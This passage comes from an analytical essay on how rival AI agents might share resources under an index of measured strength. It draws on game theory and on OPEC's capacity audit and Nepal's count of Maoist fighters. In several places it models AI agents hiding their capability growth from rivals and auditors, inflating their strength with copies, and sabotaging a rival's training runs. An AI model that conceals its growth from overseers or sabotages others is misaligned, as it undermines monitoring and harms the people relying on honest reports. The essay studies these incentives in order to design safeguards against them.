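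*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) combines several of these difficulties by extending Bergemann and colleagues' work on one-sided imitation to AI agents whose private characteristics, including capability, change over time. The designer can reward honesty in one period with more autonomy or resources in later ones. More informative monitoring gives the designer more options, but disclosing everything it finds isn't always best.

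In one benchmark case, an agent carries a fixed fraction of its private advantage into the next period, apart from random changes. The distortion caused by what the agent knew at the start shrinks to that same fraction of its previous size each period. If 80% of the advantage carries over, about a third of the distortion remains after five periods. An agreement might therefore start with cautious terms and relax them as what the members knew at the start matters less. With AI agents, this initial private knowledge could instead matter more over time, because an agent with a head start may use it to improve faster.

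Tian's designer commits in advance to how it will use everything it learns. Rivals can't do this so easily, because they have no designer and their agreement lasts only as long as the members have an interest in keeping it.

### Whether agents know their own improvement rate

So far A has known whether it was growing. Evidence from AI developers suggests that an agent might be unsure of this itself.

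In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on Epoch AI's automation scale. Work counts as "led" by AI when the AI does most of it from general instructions and people supervise.

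The result depends heavily on the level of AI involvement chosen. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. A member could therefore look slow by reporting the share of fully autonomous work, or fast by reporting the share with at least collaboration, and either figure would be true.

A month later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved.

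These two reports needn't conflict, because the share of work that AI leads is not a measure of speed. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time and everything else stayed the same. If AI cut the time for that work to zero, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If AI halved the time, research would go 1.15 times as fast, which might be hard to notice among other causes of progress. The companies may be improving at different rates, or they may have measured different things, and a rival couldn't tell which from the headline figures.

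Other evidence points to faster progress at Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the company tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Better choices should speed up research, but it is unclear by how much.

People can also misjudge their own speed. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 16 programmers worked on their own projects with and without AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to doubt what developers report about their own pace.

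Models can only partly judge what they can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On longer tasks, several became more overconfident as they went along. An agent that misjudges its present ability will probably find it even harder to predict the ability of a successor that nobody has trained yet.

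If A doesn't know its own rate, it has less to hide, and both sides face much the same uncertainty. This makes A's forecast more likely to be honest but not more accurate. A could reach 70% after sincerely telling B that it expected to stay at 60%. B would still fight if it estimated π to be above 5/9.

Outside observers might know more than either. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures such as the 26% figure. This would make growth harder to hide, though rivals would probably be reluctant to give each other's inspectors this much access. Anthropic also expects its figures to change if AI developers coordinate on their pace, so past rates may be a poor guide to how fast members would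 grow under an agreement.

### Protecting B's later share

The most direct remedy is to promise B a minimum share, or floor. In the earlier case, where everyone knows that A will grow to 70%, B gets 40 units now and needs at least 34.4 in every later period to be as well off as it would be after a conflict. A, once it has grown, needs at least 65. Any floor between 34.4 and 35 satisfies both. A floor of 35 gives B 355 units in total and leaves A with exactly what conflict would bring.

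The members could also limit how far shares move in one period. A limit of 1 unit is too loose, because B's share would fall to 30 after ten periods and B would expect only 341 units. If the 10-unit change takes 14 periods, B expects just over 350 and stays. If it takes more than 16, A does better by fighting than by waiting for its larger share.

Frequent re-measurement has the opposite effect on B, because B's share then falls sooner. If the members kept the same shares for seven periods at a time, starting now, B would expect 352 units and accept. B would fight if the shares were updated every six periods, and A would fight if they were updated every eight.

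These ranges are narrow because all three remedies rely on the same small surplus. Counted from the next period, B needs 344.4 units and A can get 650 by fighting, which leaves only 5.6 of the 1,000 units. If A grew beyond about 70.6%, nothing would be left, and no promise about later shares could satisfy both sides.

Frequent tests still limit how much A can grow unseen. If A can gain at most 5 percentage points between tests, one such gain would leave B with 355 units, so B wouldn't fight over it. But if B thought a second gain would follow, it would expect only about 314 units and would want to fight before the first. It seems better to test often and change shares slowly, so that B learns of growth early without losing its income at once.

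### Paying B before A grows

A can also transfer units to B at the start. The ratio rule gives B 310 units, 40 short of the 350 it needs. If A hands over 40 of its 60 units in the first period, it ends up with 650 units, compared with 550 from conflict. A doesn't have to promise anything beyond the ratio rule, which it will be glad to keep after it has grown. The transfer only has to be arranged so that B can't take the units and then fight before A has grown.

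Combining the payment with a floor allows for faster growth. If A grows to 75%, the highest floor it would accept is 30 units. That floor and an initial payment of 40 units together give B exactly 350.

| Remedy | If A grows to 70% | If A grows to 75% | Does it need a promise that A could later break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for B | 34.4 to 35 units | Impossible | Yes |
| Gradual change in shares | Over 14 to 16 periods | Impossible | Yes |
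| Less frequent updates | Every 7 periods | Impossible | Yes |
| Payment at the start | 40 units | Impossible: B needs 85 and A has only 60 | Only to keep to the ratio rule |
| Payment and floor | 40 units and a floor of 30 | 40 units and a floor of 30 | Yes, for the floor |

All of these figures assume that A can get more than its agreed share only by starting a conflict. If A could take 75 units and leave B to choose whether to fight, none of the remedies would work. B would give in, since fighting would then get it only 25 units, and B would foresee this from the start. A neutral program that distributes the shares automatically could help, as long as A couldn't seize control of it.

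Another approach is to change the strengths themselves. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit its new strength or transfer some of it to its rival. European powers sometimes did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others make gains too. In the running example, A could give B enough chips to hold A's share of the combined strength at 65%, so the ratio rule would give B 35 units. Once B has the chips, it no longer depends on A's goodwill. But A can't easily divide a better training method this way, and it can't take the method back after sharing it.

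A rising side might also deliberately leave some shared gains unrealised. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) uses this idea to explain why a rising country might keep trade barriers that hurt both sides. The barriers make the market less valuable, which reduces what the rival could win in a trade war. War would also make the barriers permanent, but if there is no war, the rising country can remove them once the dangerous period has passed.

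Suppose 20 of the 100 units depend on a joint project that only A can start, and a conflict would rule the project out for good. If A delays the project for one period, conflict gives B 27 units per period, worth 270. Under the ratio rule, peace gives B 32 units now and 30 in each later period, worth 302, so B chooses peace. A gets 678 units, more than the 650 it would keep after paying B at the start. This peace needs no promise from A, but it works by making conflict worse for B. B ends up with less than the 350 units it would have gotten from conflict if the project had been running.

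Liu and Wen also cite Peter Schram's work showing that a declining state can sometimes avoid a large war by using low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise. For AI agents, such conflict could mean sabotaging a rival's training runs, which an agreement would presumably forbid.

### Terms that depend on later results

When B doesn't know whether A will grow, transfers at the start are wasteful, because an A that stays at 60% compensates B for growth that never comes. A floor of 35 units avoids this. B expects at least 355 whatever it believes about A, and an A that doesn't grow gives up nothing. The members don't need to agree on π, and only how strong A might become matters, because A won't keep to the floor if it grows much beyond 70%.

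A deposit can protect B in a similar way without relying on A's later goodwill. A hands 44.4 units to a custodian, who gives them to B if A's score reaches 70% and returns them to A otherwise. If A grows, the deposit is worth 40 units to B today, just enough to keep B from fighting.

With these numbers, the custodian should wait for four flat scores before returning the deposit. If it returned the deposit after one, a growing A would hide its growth for one period, collect the 44.4 units, and then claim its larger share. A loses 10 units of share for each period it hides, so it gains by hiding for up to three periods but not for four. If the deposit earns no interest, an honest A that isn't growing loses about 18 units from the delay, much less than the 50 it would lose in a conflict. The members could make the payment proportional to the rise in A's score, so that A wouldn't lose the whole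 deposit over one lucky result.

Two members that disagree about the future might both prefer shares that depend on who turns out to be right. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell studied a related problem in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), in which two parties with different beliefs build one machine to serve them both. They proved that an efficient policy for the machine has to change how much weight it gives each party's interests. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what happened, so the party that predicts better gains influence over time.

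Suppose A and B start with weights of 60% and 40%. A thinks it has a 30% chance of growing, while B thinks the chance is 80%. Each agent's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what happens. If A grows, the weights become proportional to 0.6 × 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.8, and B's rises to 64%. If A stays level, B's weight falls to 16%. Both agents like this arrangement in advance because, by their own beliefs, A expects an average weight of about 70% and B expects about 54%.

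This has some appeal for an index because it would compensate B if the growth it feared took place. Weights aren't the same as shares, but the two match if each side's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the units it receives. In that case, A would get 36 units after growing to 70%, while conflict would bring it 65. Critch and Russell's result relies on a machine that carries out the agreed policy whatever happens. Without one, a member that can leave would break such a bet after losing it, so the bet would have to be small enough to leave A with at least 65 units after it grows.

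A can also influence the result that decides the bet. If A earns a much larger share by staying level, it will hide any growth until the bet is over. Members could bet more safely on facts that neither side controls, such as how fast AI advances outside the agreement. Those bets would protect B less, though, because they wouldn't depend directly on how fast A was growing.

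## When a member rejects its measured strength: oil quotas and Nepal's peace process

An index also needs a way to deal with a member that rejects its score. Oil exporters have argued for four decades over quotas linked to how much they could produce, and they postponed using their measurements after members objected. In Nepal, a United Nations mission had to count the fighters of a rebel army that had good reasons to exaggerate its size. The peace survived even though the count was probably far too high.

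### Reserves that grew on paper

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) limits its members' output to support the price of oil. It first set quotas in 1982, and the members then argued over how to divide the total. One possible criterion was reserves, the oil a country could still profitably extract. Each government reported its own reserves, usually without an outside audit.

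The table shows each country's reported reserves in billions of barrels, from BP's *Statistical Review of World Energy*, and its share of the six countries' total.

| Country | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | Part of total, 1980 | Part of total, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 168 | 172 | 260 | 45% | 37% |
| Kuwait | 68 | 93 | 97 | 18% | 14% |
| Iran | 58 | 59 | 93 | 16% | 13% |
| United Arab Emirates | 30 | 33 | 98 | 8% | 14% |
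| Iraq | 30 | 65 | 100 | 8% | 14% |
| Venezuela | 20 | 55 | 60 | 5% | 8% |

If OPEC had divided output among these six in proportion to reserves, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iran would have lost share over the decade, even though each raised its reserve figure by more than 40%. A country that didn't raise its figure would have lost much more. If Saudi Arabia had kept its figure at 168 billion barrels while the others raised theirs, its share would have fallen to 27%.

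Campbell and Laherrère (1998) argue in *The End of Cheap Oil* that the governments raised their reserve figures to get larger quotas. The timing of the increases and the figures reported afterward both fit this explanation. The UAE reported about 98 billion barrels in both 1990 and 2005, although it had pumped more than 10 billion in between.

The other explanation is that the old figures were too low. Western companies had run most of these fields until the 1970s and had reasons to estimate cautiously, so the governments that took over the fields may have been correcting the record. Better extraction methods can also raise reserves without any new discovery. In 2019 Saudi Arabia published an audit by the American firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton that put the country's reserves slightly above the official figure. The audit supports the Saudi figure, though it doesn't show what Saudi officials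 knew thirty years earlier. Both explanations could be true, since a government might make an honest correction when it would help most.

It's unclear how much reporting higher reserves helped members get larger quotas, because OPEC never adopted a formula tying quotas to reserves. In November 1988, just after their war, Iran and Iraq received equal quotas of 2.64 million barrels a day. Their reported reserves were nearly equal by then, but Iraq had also long demanded parity with Iran for political reasons.

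### Building capacity to bargain with

Production capacity is harder to fake than reserves, because others can see whether the oil comes out. But *On Quota Violations of OPEC Members* (Ghoddusi, Nili and Rastad, 2017) treats spare capacity, meaning usable capacity left idle, as something a member may build to bargain for a larger quota.

Suppose quotas are 80% of capacity, and a member that can produce 5 million barrels a day adds another 0.5 million. Its quota rises by 0.4 million, so it can use most of the new capacity. If every member expands by 10% and the group keeps its total output unchanged, no quota changes and all the new capacity goes unused.

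A country with idle wells really could flood the market if the agreement broke down, so the wells raise its disagreement payoff, and an index would not define them as inflation. Adding idle wells is the same wasteful buildup that the ratio rule encourages, and no audit would stop it.

### The plan to audit capacity

In November 2025 OPEC+, which joins OPEC with Russia and other exporters, agreed to base quotas on an outside assessment. SHANA's *40th OPEC+ meeting sets course for market stability through 2026* (2025) reproduces the official statement, in which the members approved a mechanism for measuring each country's maximum sustainable capacity. The results would guide the 2027 baselines, from which the group calculates its production cuts.

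Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reports that maximum sustainable capacity is defined as the most crude oil a country can reach within 90 days and then sustain on average for a full year, including planned maintenance. A short burst of production therefore doesn't count, which makes the measure harder to inflate. But countries that hold back output under a quota rarely run at full capacity for a year, so the auditor has to estimate what they could produce. The Saudi energy minister said the assessments would also consider planned drilling and new projects, which seems to leave room for argument about wells that would open after the 90 days.

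A US consulting firm would assess most members, but sanctions required other arrangements for three. A non-US firm would assess Russia and Venezuela. Iran's capacity would be set at its average output from August to October 2026, as estimated by outside sources including Argus. Unlike the other members' baselines, Iran's would therefore reflect its actual output rather than how much it could produce.

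The first round was to run from January to September 2026. Members could then repeat the process every year, starting in March 2027 for the 2028 baselines.

### What happened to the findings

The United Arab Emirates left in May 2026, after years of seeking a higher quota. It wanted to increase production sharply, and may have expected to do better alone than under any baseline an audit could support. The auditors were not due to finish until September, so their final figure can't have been the reason it left.

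In June, before Iraq had seen the result, its oil ministry called for quotas that matched sustainable capacity and presented the assessment as a response to Iraq's position, according to Xinhua's *Iraq denies plans to leave OPEC, emphasizes production quota reevaluation* (2026). By late November, Iraq was disputing the preliminary figure as too low.

Sources differ on that figure. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) puts it at 4.9 million barrels a day. *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, puts it at 5 million and names DeGolyer and MacNaughton as the auditor. *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts it under 5 million. A number just below 5 million would fit all three.

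Iraq claimed 5.2 million barrels a day, so the gap was between 4% and 6%. Brent crude closed at $90.84 a barrel on 27 November, according to the Associated Press's *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026). At that price, 0.3 million barrels a day would bring in about $10 billion a year, if Iraq could sell it all without lowering the price.

OPEC and Iraq disagreed even about how much oil Iraq was already producing. The Hindustan Times notes that OPEC's monthly report used outside estimates of 4.491 million barrels a day for October, while Iraq reported nearly 4.9 million. That gap was larger than the one over capacity.

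Even a quota based on Iraq's own measurement might not have satisfied it. Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026) reports that Iraq's deputy prime minister for energy said the country was seeking a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, 0.7 million more than the capacity it claimed. Iraq may have expected future projects to count, but the demand looks more like bargaining over its share than a dispute about measurement.

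Kazakhstan also disputed its result as too low. On 29 November the group postponed using the findings after some members asked for more talks with the consultants, to end by March 2027. It now plans to decide in June 2027, or earlier if the market allows. *Opep y aliados ratifican cooperación y fijan reunión para junio de 2027* (Guárate, 2026) reports that the group still endorsed the assessment. If the original timetable holds, members will start the second assessment while still disputing the first.

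The next day, three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving. Iraq's oil ministry denied this and called its position on the assessment "purely technical", according to Ya Libnan's *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (2026).

### What the war explains

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, on which much of the Gulf's oil trade depends. The audit is not to blame for everything that followed.

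Quarrels over quotas are older than both. Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024 after receiving a lower target than it had asked for. The UAE had also been complaining for years. Kazakhstan doesn't ship its oil through the strait, so its objection is some evidence that the audit would have caused disputes in peacetime. However, the war in Ukraine had also disrupted energy supplies in its region.

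But the war made capacity harder to measure. Xinhua reports that Iraq exported about 99.8 million barrels in February and 9.88 million in April. Its oilfields' capacity had not fallen that far, but an auditor could no longer observe them running normally. Jorge Leon, an analyst at Rystad Energy, pointed out that every country with a shortfall could credibly call it temporary. The war also increased the need for money in Iraq, which gets about 90% of its revenue from crude exports.

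The war left the group as a whole with less to lose by waiting, because members that can't fill their current quotas lose little by postponing new ones. The 17 members with quotas will have a combined target of 34.45 million barrels a day in early 2027, but Rystad expects them to produce only about 32.3 million, according to Waters in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*. The group attributed the delay to market uncertainty. Leon told AFP that the group had "bought time", according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026).

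Reuters reported that US officials had also encouraged Iraq to consider leaving while American oil companies planned new investments there, though Iraq denies that any country pressured it. An outsider can raise a member's disagreement payoff without changing its strength as measured by an index.

The audit best explains what Iraq and Kazakhstan objected to, and the war helps explain why the other members could wait. In a calmer year, the group would probably have faced the same objections but had stronger reasons to settle them before January.

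### Counting fighters in Nepal

Nepal's Maoist rebels fought the state from 1996 to 2006. Under the peace agreement, their fighters moved into camps and locked most of their weapons in containers, while a UN mission, UNMIN, monitored both armies. The number of fighters mattered because the state would support them in the camps and some might later join the national army.

The Maoists claimed about 35,000 fighters. UNMIN registered 32,250 people, then called them for interviews. To qualify, they had to have joined before 25 May 2006, when the two sides agreed on a ceasefire code of conduct, and to have turned 18 by then. By UNMIN's count, 8,640 never came to an interview, 2,973 were too young and 1,035 had joined too late. That left 19,602 verified fighters.

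In January 2008 the Maoist leader, Pushpa Kamal Dahal, known as Prachanda, told an audience at one of the camps that the real number of fighters had been 7,000 to 8,000. He explained that the party had got about 20,000 through verification by claiming 35,000. Nepali television broadcast a recording of the speech in May 2009, just after he resigned as prime minister. Dahal said he had been trying to raise his fighters' morale, and UNMIN defended its work.

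The number of weapons gives some reason to believe the lower figure. UNMIN registered about 3,475, or one for every 5.6 verified fighters. With 8,000 fighters, it would have been one for every 2.3. This isn't proof, because guerrillas can serve without guns and the Maoists could have hidden some. But the verification tested only age and date of joining, so a party supporter with the right dates and a consistent story could presumably have passed without ever having fought.

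### What the higher number won

The inflated count brought money to the Maoist side. In November 2011 the parties agreed to pay fighters who chose to retire 500,000 to 800,000 rupees each, depending on rank. Of the 17,052 fighters who remained, 15,624 eventually took the money, which cost the state at least 7.8 billion rupees. Paying 8,000 people at the lowest rate would have cost 4 billion.

The Maoists gained much less in the army. The 2011 agreement allowed at most 6,500 former fighters to join, regardless of how many UNMIN had verified. The higher count may have helped the Maoists get that limit, since 6,500 is a third of 19,602 but about four-fifths of 8,000. Only 1,422 joined in the end.

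The count of Maoist fighters did not set the party's share of political power, by formula or otherwise. The Maoists received 83 of the 330 seats in the interim parliament in January 2007, before UNMIN had registered any fighters. In the election of April 2008 they won 220 of the 575 elected seats and became the largest party. A reputation for strength may have helped them both times.

This is probably one reason why the peace held. The lie cost the government money but didn't give the Maoists control of the state. The national army had more than 90,000 soldiers, far more than the Maoist force whether that force had 8,000 members or 20,000. Both sides also had other reasons to keep the peace. Neither had won after ten years of war, and the Maoists had found a way to power through elections. One case can't show which reason mattered most, but it suggests that an agreement can survive a bad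 measurement when the largest stakes don't depend on the measurement.

### Agreeing on what counts and how much error to allow

Members should define the measure and its margin of error before anyone sees a result. OPEC+ had a definition, but the one Argus quotes includes no margin of error. A margin would have mattered in Iraq's case. At 5%, an assessment of 5 million barrels a day would cover anything up to 5.25 million, including Iraq's 5.2 million, but an assessment of 4.9 million would reach only 5.15 million.

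Members also have to decide whether to accept a claim that differs from the assessor's figure by less than the margin. If they do, every member will claim the top of the margin. It would be better for the assessor's figure to stand unless a member can show that it is wrong by more than the margin.

Fairly large errors may be tolerable. In the running example, B would stay even if a test gave it 33 points instead of 40. The ratio rule would then give B 35.5 units, still more than the 35 it would get from conflict. B would complain, with good reason, but it couldn't credibly threaten to leave.

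Nepal's clear criteria allowed UNMIN to reject thousands of people without ending the peace process, although the Maoists held up verification for several weeks in 2007 because they objected to how UNMIN was doing it. The criteria made the count easier to finish but did not make it a more accurate measure of strength, since members could agree on a definition that measured the wrong thing.

### Getting a second opinion

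A member that distrusts one assessor should be able to turn to another that the members have named in advance. In the OPEC+ dispute, members instead asked for more talks with the same consultants. There is no evidence that the consultants were biased, but Saudi Arabia, which opposed Iraq's request, had been one of their clients. A suspicious member might have accepted the same figure more readily from another assessor.

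Using more assessors doesn't guarantee that a member will accept the result. OPEC+ had three outside firms assess Angola before setting its 2024 target at 1.11 million barrels a day. Angola wanted 1.18 million, 6% more, and left the group. Additional assessments can help when a member doubts the measurement, but not when it just wants a larger share.

One remedy is to make the second assessor choose whichever of the two existing figures is closer to its own estimate, with no compromise allowed. If the auditor had said 4.9 million and Iraq 5.2 million, Iraq's figure would have won if the second assessor's estimate was above 5.05 million. If Iraq had claimed 5.9 million, that estimate would have had to be above 5.4 million, so exaggerating would have reduced Iraq's chance of winning.

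In Nepal, a second team repeating the same interviews would probably have reached a similar number, while a team that started with the weapons might have asked why there were so few. The second assessor should therefore use a different method where possible, and the members need to agree beforehand on how to compare the results.

### Dividing the resource during a dispute

While members argue, the agreement still has to set each one's share. OPEC+ kept the old quotas, which avoided a period without any but benefited any member that preferred them to new ones. Russia, for example, produced 8.4 million barrels a day in October against a quota of almost 10 million, according to the Hürriyet Daily News, so an assessment could well have lowered its quota. Iraq, by contrast, held up the assessment but did not get the higher quota it wanted, so keeping the old quotas gave it a reason to settle.

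Suppose A and B have been dividing 100 units 60/40, and a new test implies a 66/34 split. If the old shares continue until the dispute ends, B gains 6 units for every period it prolongs the dispute. If the new shares take effect at once, A has the same reason to delay. A custodian could instead hold the disputed 6 units and later give them to whoever turns out to be right. In the meantime, A would get 60 units and B would get 34. Whichever side was right would then be getting 1 unit less than it would from conflict, so it would wait only if it trusted the custodian and expected a fairly quick decision.

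OPEC+ already does something similar. Under its compensation mechanism, members that overproduce make up for it with later cuts. The same mechanism could let a disputed baseline take effect provisionally and correct the difference afterwards. This would be harder with votes, because reducing a member's votes later wouldn't reverse a decision that its extra votes had already carried. Decisions that depended on the disputed votes would have to wait.

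In Nepal, the default was that fighters stayed in the camps and weapons stayed in storage while the parties argued about what would happen to them. This lasted about five years and was expensive, but neither side could turn the delay into a large military advantage.

### Putting a price on leaving

If a member loses nothing by leaving, it can threaten to leave whenever it dislikes a score. Had Iraq left and produced more, it would probably have earned less on each barrel, because more oil on the market tends to lower the price. Iraq's revenue from 5.2 million barrels a day would be the same as from 4.9 million if the price fell by a little over $5 a barrel. For the UAE, the expected gain from much higher production evidently outweighed the loss from lower prices.

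Members can post deposits that they forfeit if they leave, adding to what they would already lose by leaving. Suppose a test underrates A, so that A gets 53 units when conflict would bring it 55. With future units discounted as before, A would gain 20 units by leaving, so a deposit of more than 20 would keep it in. But the other members could then exploit A by giving it poor scores, knowing that it would lose more by leaving than by staying. A member that leaves should therefore get its deposit back if the second assessor finds that it was right and the others still refuse to correct its share.

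Letting a member step back without leaving can also help. Nepal's Maoists quit the government in September 2007 and returned in December without abandoning the peace process, in which they had a lot to lose. Iraq reportedly preferred suspension to a full exit, which may have served a similar purpose. An agreement between AI agents could let a member suspend its participation in some decisions for a fixed time while inspections and the ban on attacks continued.

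### Disputes between AI agents

AI agents could settle some disputes more easily than oil exporters can, because an agent could give two assessors identical copies of itself, with a fingerprint of the weights to prove that they matched. Iraq can't do that with its oilfields. The agent's assessors could both test it at the same time, without waiting for a war to end.

Assessors could also repeat the tests cheaply to reduce random error, so members could set a narrower margin of error than would be reasonable for oil. But repetition would not resolve a dispute over which tests should count.

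Copying would also make it much easier to inflate a headcount. The Maoists had to find thousands of people with plausible stories, while an agent with enough chips could start thousands of copies in moments. An index should therefore count the chips that could keep copies running through a conflict, not the copies running on inspection day.

Agents could face a version of the Hormuz problem. If an attack or a power failure shut down half of A's data centres, A would call the loss temporary and B would want the index to reflect it at once. The index should depend on how long A would remain weakened if the agreement ended. A failure that takes a week to repair might hardly affect A's disagreement payoff, whereas losing chips it couldn't replace would reduce that payoff for years. The definition should specify in advance which of these losses counts.

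Speed would be the greatest difficulty. If OPEC+ decides in June 2027, about 17 months will have passed since its first assessment began. Oilfields change slowly enough that much of the work may still be useful. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 19-fold in the same time. Members would have to settle each dispute about a frozen copy within days or weeks, and use the result only to correct past shares. Current shares would have to follow newer tests, even while members argued about the old ones.
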